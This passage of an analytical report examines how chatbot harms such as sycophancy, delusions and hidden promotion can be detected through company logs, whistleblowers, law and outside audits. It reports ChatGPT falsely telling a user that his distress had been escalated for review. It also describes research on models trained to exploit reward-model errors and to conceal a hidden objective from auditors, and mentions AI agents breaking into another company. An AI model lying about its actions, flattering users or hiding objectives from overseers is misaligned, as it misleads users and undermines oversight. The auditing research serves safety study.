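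Part of this difference comes from how the researchers identified the cases. They could often recognise a distorted action only because the user expressed regret, and people who express regret naturally give poor ratings. The researchers would not have counted someone who sent Claude's message and never mentioned it again. But the signs of a distorted belief included users thanking Claude for opening their eyes, and those users are likely to give a thumbs-up. The above-average ratings for potential are sounder evidence, because the researchers defined potential by what happened in the conversation, not by whether the user was pleased.

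Complaints are therefore a better signal of some harms than of others. Someone who sends a bad message may get an angry reply within the hour, but someone who comes to believe in a conspiracy may never be corrected so clearly. A company that examined only thumbs-down conversations would tend to find the regretted messages and miss the false beliefs.

The ratings have other weaknesses. They come from people who chose to press a button, and each one applies to a whole conversation, so it can't show which reply the user liked. No one knows whether the same people would have rated a franker answer just as highly.

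Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model, which developers use to predict which answers people will like, would favour disempowering responses. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit such responses, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used a standard Anthropic preference model to select the best answers. The selected answers were about as likely to be disempowering as answers picked at random. The preference model was less biased towards disempowering answers than the thumbs-up data would suggest, but it did not make them less frequent either.

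Over the year of ratings, conversations with moderate or severe potential became more common, especially from about June 2025. Claude may have gotten worse, users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or people who once complained about basic mistakes may no longer have had any to report. Anthropic could not check the trend in ordinary conversations because it keeps those for only a limited time. An AI company that starts measuring too late can lose the chance to study a slow change.

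### From percentages to people

Anthropic counted conversations, while OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of users who show signs of serious trouble in a given week. The third column below converts these shares into numbers of people, using the roughly 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
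|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs* added the three groups and got nearly three million people. OpenAI warns that some people are in more than one group, which would make that total too high. From these figures alone, the actual number could be between 1.2 million and almost three million.

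False alarms could change the estimate much more. If one user in 10,000 really shows signs of psychosis or mania, and OpenAI's system catches every one of them but also wrongly flags six in every 10,000 other users, it will report 0.07%, and six out of seven of the people it flags will be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives, but it does not say how many in its announcement. The system will also miss some people, which lowers the estimate.

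Even a perfect count would not show how many people ChatGPT had harmed, because a user might have been psychotic before opening the app, and ChatGPT might have responded well. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut unsatisfactory responses by 65% in difficult mental health conversations, but its announcement does not give the rate before or after. A 65% fall could be from 30% to about 10%, or from 3% to about 1%, so nobody outside the company can work out how many of the 560,000 people got a bad answer.

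What counts as a bad answer is also partly a matter of opinion. Clinicians who graded the responses for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

### Later figures from OpenAI

When these estimates came out, the technology newsletter Platformer hoped that OpenAI would publish new ones within six months or a year, to show whether the problems had become less common. Four months later, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) said that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and described new tests that simulate long conversations, but it did not update the percentages. If the percentages had stayed the same, user growth alone would have raised the number of people with possible signs of psychosis or mania to about 630,000 a week.

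OpenAI does publish other results from its logs. Its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) uses aggregated data to show that people are using ChatGPT more often and for a wider range of tasks. In October 2026 it published its first report on teenagers, who used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). Fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without stopping.

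An average of 15 minutes is reassuring about most teenagers but gives no information about the heaviest users, who are the most likely to be in difficulty. Two per cent can also be a lot of teenagers. If ten million used ChatGPT, it would be 200,000.

OpenAI also said that nearly half of teenagers paused or ended the chat within five minutes of seeing a reminder to take a break, according to 凤凰网科技, a Chinese technology outlet. OpenAI presented this as a sign that its measures were working, but some of those teenagers would have stopped anyway, especially after a long session. To find out how many, OpenAI could withhold the reminder from some teenagers chosen at random and compare the two groups.

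### Heavy users and voice chats

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) combined OpenAI's logs with a four-week experiment that the company ran with the MIT Media Lab. Fang and colleagues found that participants in that experiment ended up slightly less lonely. Automatic classifiers searched more than three million logged conversations for signs such as loneliness, dependence or ChatGPT calling a user by a pet name. A pop-up survey also received 4,076 replies.

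Phang and colleagues followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for up to three months. Most users rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, but a small number triggered them in more than half of their conversations. The researchers conclude that an average across all users could easily hide an effect on this group. An outsider who collected a few hundred ordinary chat histories might not find any of these people.

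Logs alone would also have been misleading about voice chats. In an early sample of nearly 400,000 conversations, most emotional signs were three to ten times as common in voice chats as in text chats. But in the trial, which assigned people to voice or text at random, the researchers found no clear evidence that talking aloud makes people emotionally involved with ChatGPT. The likely explanation for the difference is that people who want an emotional conversation choose to have it by voice.

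Even the trial did not establish whether heavy use harms people. Participants who spent longer with ChatGPT socialised less by the end (a correlation of −0.22), but they chose how long to spend. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the trial. In the logs, the number of emotional conversations rose over the three months for some heavy users and fell for others, and the researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or events in the users' lives had caused these changes.

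OpenAI could run far larger experiments on its ordinary users, as Facebook did in 2012. Phang and colleagues argue that users should know about any experiment on their emotional well-being and agree to it first. They are right, but this means the company's best evidence about harm will also come from volunteers.

### What outsiders cannot check

Outsiders can inspect some of these methods. Sharma and colleagues published their prompts and rating scales, partly so that other companies could measure the same things, and the OpenAI and MIT team published its classifier prompts. A university could run either set of prompts on donated conversations. OpenAI's October 2025 estimates are harder to examine because the announcement only outlines the detailed internal definitions of each sign used to make them.

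None of this lets anyone go back to the original conversations and check the counts. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, included the paper by Sharma and colleagues in its 2026 programme, but its reviewers presumably had to take the conversation data on trust. This matters because a Claude model judged whether Claude had flattered people too much, and it could miss the same kinds of flattery that Claude fails to notice in its own replies.

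Companies also choose what to publish, so readers can't know which analyses, if any, they withheld. The published studies did include unflattering findings. Anthropic reported that its users liked conversations that could mislead them, and OpenAI reported that more than a million people a week showed signs of suicidal planning. None of the studies measured hidden promotion or changes in political opinion. Courts and regulators can sometimes demand records that a company would rather not release, but they have to know which records to request.

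### What users believe a month later

Someone reading a chat log can see that a user asked Claude about a conspiracy theory in May and ended up agreeing with it, but can't tell whether she still believed it in June if she never raised the subject again. She may have forgotten it, talked herself out of it, or left her job because of it. Sharma and colleagues could not have followed her even if she had returned, because they examined each conversation separately. They say this probably made them undercount the harm, since people who regret following Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

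Small changes of opinion are even harder to find in logs. Someone who asks ChatGPT about immigration usually wants information and has no reason to state her own view before or after the answer. Even if the logs showed that she had read 20 one-sided answers, they would not show whether her opinion had changed.

A company could survey its users. Phang and colleagues linked survey replies to the conversations of about 400 users, and found more emotional signs among those who called ChatGPT a friend. OpenAI could use similar pop-ups to ask the same people about their opinions every few months. Detecting a half-percentage-point rise in the share of people who change their minds would take about 116,000 participants, which is only about one in every 7,800 of ChatGPT's weekly users. OpenAI would still need to randomly vary what different groups saw, with their consent.

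### Logs that nobody reads in time

The delusion cases are easier to find because both the user and the chatbot leave written evidence. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed Allan Brooks's transcript with Brooks's permission. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), he reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. If the company had run those tools on Brooks's account and acted on the results, it could have noticed the problem well before he did.

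Brooks also tried to complain in the chat once he realised what had happened. ChatGPT falsely told him that it would pass the conversation to OpenAI for review and that his distress had automatically triggered an internal alert. A user who believed this might not have complained again.

Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that reads some ChatGPT conversations but cannot keep up with the millions of messages it has to go through.

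## Insiders as witnesses to what companies knew

Employees of a chatbot company have information that outsiders can't get from test accounts. They know which records the company keeps, and they see the figures managers watch, the warnings managers reject, the arguments before a launch and the written rules for a model's behaviour.

### The Facebook Papers

The main precedent comes from social media. According to the Shorenstein Center, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, revealed internal documents to Congress and news organisations in September 2021. The thousands of pages became known as the Facebook Papers. Fortune (2021) reported that they depict a company that had abundant data on the harms it caused but little will to act, and that overlooked or ignored serious problems its staff had uncovered.

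The best-known documents concern teenagers on Instagram, which Facebook owned. The Wall Street Journal quoted the heading of a 2019 slide, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". Facebook's head of research, Raychoudhury, pointed out in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (2021) that the one in three were girls who had already reported body image problems, not all teenage girls. Of those girls, 22% said Instagram made them feel better and 45.5% said it made no difference. On the other 11 of the slide's 12 issues, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who struggled said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

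Raychoudhury was right about the heading, but Facebook's own researchers had written it. Her objection is less fair to the Journal, which had said the research was about girls who experience these issues.

Another dispute was about which group the percentages should be based on. The Journal reported that among teenagers with suicidal thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of American users traced them to Instagram. Raychoudhury replied that these teenagers made up about 1% of everyone surveyed. The survey had 2,605 participants, so both sides were describing roughly 26 teenagers, too few for a precise estimate.

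Raychoudhury also stressed that the research did not measure cause and effect, and that some of it relied on only 40 teenagers. In notes added to the slides, Facebook called the method "not fit" for evaluating causal claims. This objection applies equally to concluding that Instagram harms girls and to concluding that it helps them, since both conclusions depend on asking teenagers how the app made them feel. A girl whose opinion of her body had slowly worsened, but who had never connected this with Instagram, would have answered that it made no difference.

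The Facebook Papers are therefore weak evidence of what Instagram did to teenagers and strong evidence of what Facebook's researchers had told their colleagues.

### Meta's rules for its chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters revealed the internal chatbot rules of Meta, Facebook's parent company, a document of more than 200 pages setting out for staff and contractors which replies to treat as acceptable. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carried the Reuters article. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

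The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots would flirt with teenagers, but Meta's staff might not have known. The document showed that they had considered such replies and permitted them, which test conversations could not have established. It did not show how many children had these conversations or how the conversations affected them.

Meta confirmed that the document was authentic but called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with its policies. It removed them, apparently because Reuters had asked about them. Senator Markey's office complained that Meta had made no revisions until Reuters exposed the rules, but the removal came shortly before the story was published.

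More evidence emerged in a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general, who obtained Meta's internal messages and filed some of them in court. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reports that in January 2024 Meta's head of child safety policy objected to romantic AI characters that were under 18, and the company's global safety head agreed. Two months later, employees were discussing "Romance AI chatbots" that under-18s would be allowed to use. One wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls, but that the managers in charge of AI had refused, saying the decision was made by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive.

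These messages make it harder to believe that the 2025 rules were a simple mistake, because senior staff had been arguing about romantic chatbots for more than a year. They are weaker evidence about Zuckerberg, who wrote none of them. One employee relayed that Zuckerberg wanted to keep explicit conversations away from at least younger teenagers. Meta accused the attorney general of cherry-picking, and readers can't rule that out because plaintiffs, like leakers, choose which documents to make public.

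### How OpenAI came to launch a flattering model

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their account of ChatGPT's effects on vulnerable users. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. OpenAI had already admitted that some testers had misgivings about the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, and the interviews revealed more about how the company had weighed those misgivings.

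OpenAI had narrowed many candidate versions down to a handful and tested them on users. Users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and four employees said users were also more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then gave HH what the company calls a "vibe check" and found it too prone to prolonging conversations and validating users with extravagant language. The team set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss the problem, but OpenAI still released HH.

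By then the rate at which users returned had become an important measure at OpenAI. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, recalled that some colleagues had objected when the company began tracking usage closely in 2023. A spokesperson said OpenAI watches return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful. They often do show that, but the measure doesn't distinguish someone who returns every day for help with spreadsheets from someone who returns every day for praise.

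OpenAI's rollback of HH was also less complete than it appeared. The company went back to GG, a version from late March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and those included GG. GG had been in use for about a month without the company having to withdraw it.

Employees also described a warning from OpenAI's research. In the four-week experiment with the MIT Media Lab, the heaviest users had the worst outcomes on average, and safety researchers then suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some colleagues thought the study too small and not rigorous enough. The researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team, and the idea lapsed until reports of severe harm appeared months later. OpenAI could have tested a break reminder with little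 effort instead of waiting for stronger evidence, even though the doubts about the study were reasonable.

In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily active users 5% by the end of the year. This is good evidence that OpenAI's staff were under pressure, but not that anyone made ChatGPT more flattering in response.

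### Former employees who use their names

Readers can consider a named witness's motives and what that person could have seen. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, became alarmed in 2020 that vulnerable people were confiding in Replika, which then ran on OpenAI's technology. She tested the underlying model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. Some colleagues shared her concern, while others argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her account shows that OpenAI's staff were debating emotional dependence two years before ChatGPT existed, but not that anyone predicted the flattering update.

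Steven Adler, who later analysed Allan Brooks's transcript, worked on safety at OpenAI during the same period. In an October 2025 New York Times essay, he responded to Altman's statement that the company had mitigated ChatGPT's serious mental health problems. Adler argued that OpenAI should publish evidence rather than expect the public to take its word.

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who spent two years at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026 as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She explained her decision in the same newspaper. She did not consider advertising wrong in itself, and she expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's rules. But she feared that the company, which held an unprecedented record of people's medical fears, relationships and beliefs, would later break those rules because it needed revenue. She was making an informed forecast and did not report that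 a sponsor had changed any of ChatGPT's answers.

Testimony like this can tell investigators what to request. After the Times article, lawyers could ask for the test results for HH and the messages about its tone. *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena on 12 June 2026 for records on subjects including sycophancy, advertising and user retention. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October refer to several whistleblowers. They present sycophancy as evidence that the company worked to manipulate users and build dependency, which they still have to prove (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

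### What the company never measured

An insider can reveal only what the company measured or someone there noticed. While users were developing delusions in spring 2025, OpenAI's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company was not yet searching conversations for self-harm or psychological distress. An employee who copied all of that team's files could not have given a reporter a count of distressed users.

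Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, used leaked documents to show that human reviewers read some of the prompts people send to ChatGPT, including sensitive ones, to help improve OpenAI's models. But none of these leaks or interviews included an internal measurement of a shift in users' opinions, and a whistleblower cannot find one at a company that has never surveyed those opinions.

Leaks can also make companies reluctant to study the harms their products may cause. The day after the Journal's article about Instagram, Zuckerberg emailed senior executives to ask whether the company should change its approach to research on social issues. He wrote that Apple "doesn't seem to study any of this stuff" and that this had worked surprisingly well for it. The Verge's *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues* describes the exchange, which became public through the New Mexico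 case.

A product executive listed options ranging from bringing sensitive research under central control to disbanding the teams that did it. The executives chose central control, and Meta says it still studies subjects such as teenagers' well-being. One of the executives, Javier Olivan, thought continuing the research was the responsible choice but suggested limiting it to problems already clearly correlated with use of the products. That limit would exclude the least visible harms, because researchers can't know whether a correlation exists until they look for it.

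Zuckerberg had a point about the incentives, because a company that studies its harms can look worse than one that doesn't if its findings leak. A lack of embarrassing documents is therefore poor evidence that a chatbot is safe, unless the company was required to look for harms.

### Agreements not to criticise

Employees who expose corporate fraud often lose their jobs. In May 2024 Vox reported that people leaving OpenAI also risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to promise never to criticise the company. After the report, OpenAI said it had never taken back such shares, and it released most former employees from the promise. Such an agreement can suppress evidence of subtle harms because it covers all criticism, whether or not the company has broken a law.

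The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism over risks and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies to protect employees who go public after other routes have failed. They said ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They named manipulation as one of those risks, so the protections they sought would cover an employee with evidence of subtle persuasion. But they asked for voluntary commitments, which an employee can't enforce unless a company turns them into a contract.

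### Whether the law would protect a report about persuasion

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees at companies that develop the most advanced models if their job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a breach of the act or a danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk", which is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Only specified kinds of incident count, such as a model helping someone make weapons or escaping its developer's control.

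Neither a slight political slant that reaches 100 million people nor 60 unconnected suicides would involve such an incident. An employee who studies user retention may not be covered. One other provision of SB 53 might apply, because it forbids large developers to mislead the public about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. Google added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, so a false statement about how it handles that risk might violate this provision. OpenAI, however, had removed persuasion from its framework's tracked risks that April.

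An older California law protects any company's employees when they report suspected lawbreaking to a government agency or a manager. If OpenAI let payments alter ChatGPT's recommendations after promising not to, an employee could reasonably suspect that it was deceiving consumers.

European rules come closest to covering subtle persuasion. The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office opened a channel for anonymous reports of suspected breaches. From August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive was due to protect people who report breaches of the AI Act. It already covered reports about breaches of consumer law, including rules against disguised advertising. The AI Act's requirement of significant harm would still exclude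 many cases, such as a reader being steered to a $7.40 book.

US senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect whistleblowers who report security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, breaches of federal law involving AI, or failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Federal law forbids deceptive commercial practices, so reports of hidden promotion by a chatbot could qualify for protection. The table gives a likely reading of each law, though no court has ruled on most of these questions.

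| | Delusions among heavy users | Hidden promotion | Small shift in opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| Older Californian law | If the company broke a law | Probably | Probably not |
| EU rules | Possibly | Probably | Probably not |
| Proposed US act | Possibly, as a danger to health | Probably | Probably not |

These protections also depend on whom the employee tells. The two California laws and the proposed federal act protect reports to officials or within the company, not leaks to newspapers. The EU directive does protect people who go public, but only in limited circumstances, for example after the authorities have failed to act. Yet press coverage led Meta to change its chatbot rules.

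Haugen got around part of this problem by complaining to the Securities and Exchange Commission that Facebook had misled investors about what it knew. The harm does not have to be illegal for such a complaint to succeed, and informants can receive 10% to 30% of large penalties. Such complaints may become more useful at OpenAI, which, according to Tech Times, filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026. But investors would have to care about the harm, and a slight change in users' opinions might not affect the share price.

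### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company was not more specific, according to the Associated Press report published by ABC News as *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

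The researchers dispute this. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Korbak says he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, an independent evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a break-in by its AI agents at another company, Hugging Face. He replied that talking to METR was his job.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a fuller account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny leaking to the press and say that they never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They write that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while Korbak worked on it, and that Balesni kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. By their account, she had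 asked for that access to be removed, later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the findings of OpenAI's investigation. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing work the company had encouraged.

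The disagreement could affect what the public learns about flattery and advertising, even though it concerned neither. Korbak and colleagues fear that the dismissals have made their former coworkers afraid to speak. They write that if conduct that was normal a month earlier can now end a career, everyone at OpenAI has to guess what is allowed. Nobody has measured this effect, and some staff were already afraid to talk to reporters in 2025. An employee with evidence that a popular model flatters its users would face the same uncertainty, with less legal protection than someone reporting a catastrophic risk.

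Later that month, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). Their request has no legal force. The three researchers had also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety auditors work inside the company. In November, OpenAI began hosting METR and three other organisations.

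## Outside audits with access to company data or model internals

An auditor working inside a company can see much of what an employee sees without anyone having to leak it. This access could greatly help auditors detect harms that nobody complains about, because the company holds the records most likely to reveal them, such as old model versions, training signals, A/B test results and conversation logs. But auditors need permission to see those records and a reason to look for flattery or persuasion, and so far most auditors with privileged access have looked for other dangers.

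### What auditors can do with more access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue for letting auditors see more than a chatbot's replies. A tester who can only send prompts can show that a fault exists by triggering it, but can't show that a fault is absent, however many prompts they send. The tester also can't study the parts of a product separately. If ChatGPT's answers to distressed users change, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI changed the model, its hidden instructions or a safety filter.

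Auditors with white-box access can also retrain the model to see whether unwanted behaviour returns. Casper and colleagues call access to the company's training data, documentation, deployment details and internal test results "outside-the-box" access.

Internal documents may be more useful than model weights for detecting flattery. An auditor who read OpenAI's notes on the April 2025 update to GPT-4o could have seen that it used a new thumbs-up signal and had not been tested for sycophancy. They could then have sent the old and new versions the same prompts. If flattery rose from 5% to 6% of replies, detecting the rise would take about 8,150 replies from each version. Collecting that many by pasting prompts into the app would be a huge job, but an auditor could do it easily with access to run both versions automatically, using the app's own instructions and filters.

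Casper and colleagues also describe how auditors could use a model's internal activity to test for sycophancy. An auditor who worries that a model gives different answers to conservatives and liberals could train a simple classifier to guess the user's politics from that activity. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't adapting its answers to the user's politics. That failure is stronger evidence than a set of balanced replies.

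That reassuring result is unlikely with a modern chatbot, which has to represent a user's stated politics to follow the conversation. If the classifier succeeds, the auditor still has to check whether the chatbot's answers differ with the user's politics. The test would also miss a model that flatters everyone equally.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, that it carries fewer risks than deeper access, and that its results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. That guarantee holds only if auditors test the product people use. Kirgis and colleagues, for example, found far more harmful behaviour from GPT-4o through the API than in the chat interface.

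### The model with a hidden objective

The best-known test of whether access helps is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a model to get high scores from the scoring systems that developers use in training, including by exploiting those systems' errors. They trained it on invented documents describing 52 such errors, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They also trained the model not to reveal what it was doing.

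Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective within three days. The fourth, which could only send prompts through an API, did not find it. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data and using sparse autoencoders, tools that separate a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts.

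This result is encouraging, but it comes from only four teams. If one of them was going to fail regardless of access, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without access.

A larger follow-up, *AuditBench* (2026), found a smaller advantage for white-box methods. Its 56 models each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as excessive deference to users, and would not disclose it when asked. An AI investigator tried to identify the behaviour with different sets of tools. White-box tools sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with black-box tools that used other models to write varied prompts. The behaviour was easier to identify in models that had learned it from written documents than in those that had learned it from example conversations.

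Giving an AI auditor more material does not reliably help either. Slater and colleagues tested models for sycophancy, which they measured by whether a model would support a bad code change under pressure from the user. Letting the same auditor model browse real software cut the odds of a higher sycophancy score by about 70% for one target model and more than tripled them for the other. These figures are rough because each combination had only 20 runs.

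### Why an unplanned tendency is harder to find

The teams in the Marks experiment had an advantage that real auditors lack, because the training data contained documents describing the errors the model exploited. A model can also learn to flatter from millions of thumbs-up clicks, which contain no written description of the behaviour. That may make flattery harder to detect, since *AuditBench* found that behaviour learned from examples was harder to find than behaviour learned from documents.

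A planted objective is also easier to recognise. An auditor who keeps finding chocolate in recipes knows something is odd, but praise for a user's business plan could be ordinary politeness. The researchers who planted the objective can also tell auditors whether they identified it correctly. Nobody can do that for a commercial model, and comparing it with an earlier version may not help if that version was also flattering, like the one OpenAI restored in April 2025.

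In one respect, though, ordinary flattery is easier to find, because the company has not trained the model to hide it. Testers already find plenty of it by reading replies, but they lack evidence of how much it changes users, and they cannot get that evidence by inspecting the model's weights.

Hidden promotion is more like a planted objective. If a company tells its chatbot to favour a sponsor, the instruction must be recorded somewhere, perhaps in a system prompt, a training document or the software that selects advertisements. OpenAI promises that advertising does not alter ChatGPT's replies, and an auditor with access to all of these could check that far more directly than someone comparing thousands of shopping answers. Favouritism that a model picked up from its training data, without any instruction, would still be hard to trace.

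### METR's review of Anthropic

METR has published several reviews based on material that Anthropic did not make public. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

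Jurkovic and colleagues read an internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so even this limited access affected their assessment.

The review was very limited, however, and Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as "relatively lightweight". They relied entirely on the internal report and did not search Anthropic's systems for examples that the company had left out of both versions.

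A later review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), was based on much better access. Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

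Neither review covered whether Claude flatters people or changes their opinions. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers topics such as whether models have hidden abilities or deliberately underperform. It treats catastrophic harm as less likely to come from customers' use than from Anthropic's own use of its models. A model could pass this review and still praise the bad ideas of millions of people.

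### What laws and agreements require

As of December 2026, four legal or voluntary arrangements could give outsiders more access. The table gives a likely reading of each.

| Arrangement | Status | Could outsiders see conversations? | Could they study effects on users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act | In force for very large platforms and search engines | Possibly, if the chatbot is covered | Yes, if the chatbot is covered |
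| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, in use since 2025 | Not required | Possibly, in tests for manipulation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | Probably not | Probably not |
| White House accord | Voluntary, with auditors due by 31 December 2026 | Not required | Not required |

Article 40 is the most promising for finding unreported harms. It lets approved researchers request non-public data to study "systemic risks", which include effects on elections, public health and users' mental well-being. A national regulator approves the researchers, so the company can't pick friendly ones. Under rules that took effect in October 2025, the data can include records of what individual users saw and the results of A/B tests. Researchers could use these to look for small average changes that no single user would notice.

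Article 40, however, was written for social media and search. It applies only to services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. Grok has the clearest connection to it because it runs inside X, a designated platform, though Grok's separate app may not be covered. ChatGPT's search feature is large enough, with about 120 million monthly EU users by OpenAI's count in 2025. But if the Commission treats ChatGPT only as a search engine, researchers might get data on its web searches and not on its conversations about, for example, a user's marriage.

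The EU's code of practice addresses persuasion more directly. Companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act, though Meta declined to sign it. The code names harmful manipulation as one of four major risks that companies must assess. It also requires outside evaluators in many cases, with exceptions if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if the company can't find anyone qualified. These evaluators get access to the model but not to users' conversations. The code defines manipulation as a strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, a definition that may exclude unintended flattery.

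Illinois passed the first American state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The law resembles California's SB 53, which concerns catastrophic risks, so its auditors will probably spend little time checking whether a chatbot praises its users too much.

The American deadline is much closer. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also promised minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, a response to the year's break-ins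 by AI agents. The accord is nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes, and a company could keep every promise in it without its auditor looking at how the chatbot affects users.

### Who pays, who selects and who may publish

Access is of little use if auditors have too much to lose by displeasing the company. Financial auditors can see a company's books, yet they exposed only about a tenth of the externally revealed frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied. One possible reason is that their clients choose and pay them.

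Anthropic's arrangement with METR avoids the payment problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Anthropic does not pay METR, and METR takes no donations from AI companies or their staff, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Individuals, charities and government bodies fund METR. Six of its staff now have office space, company laptops and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment team.

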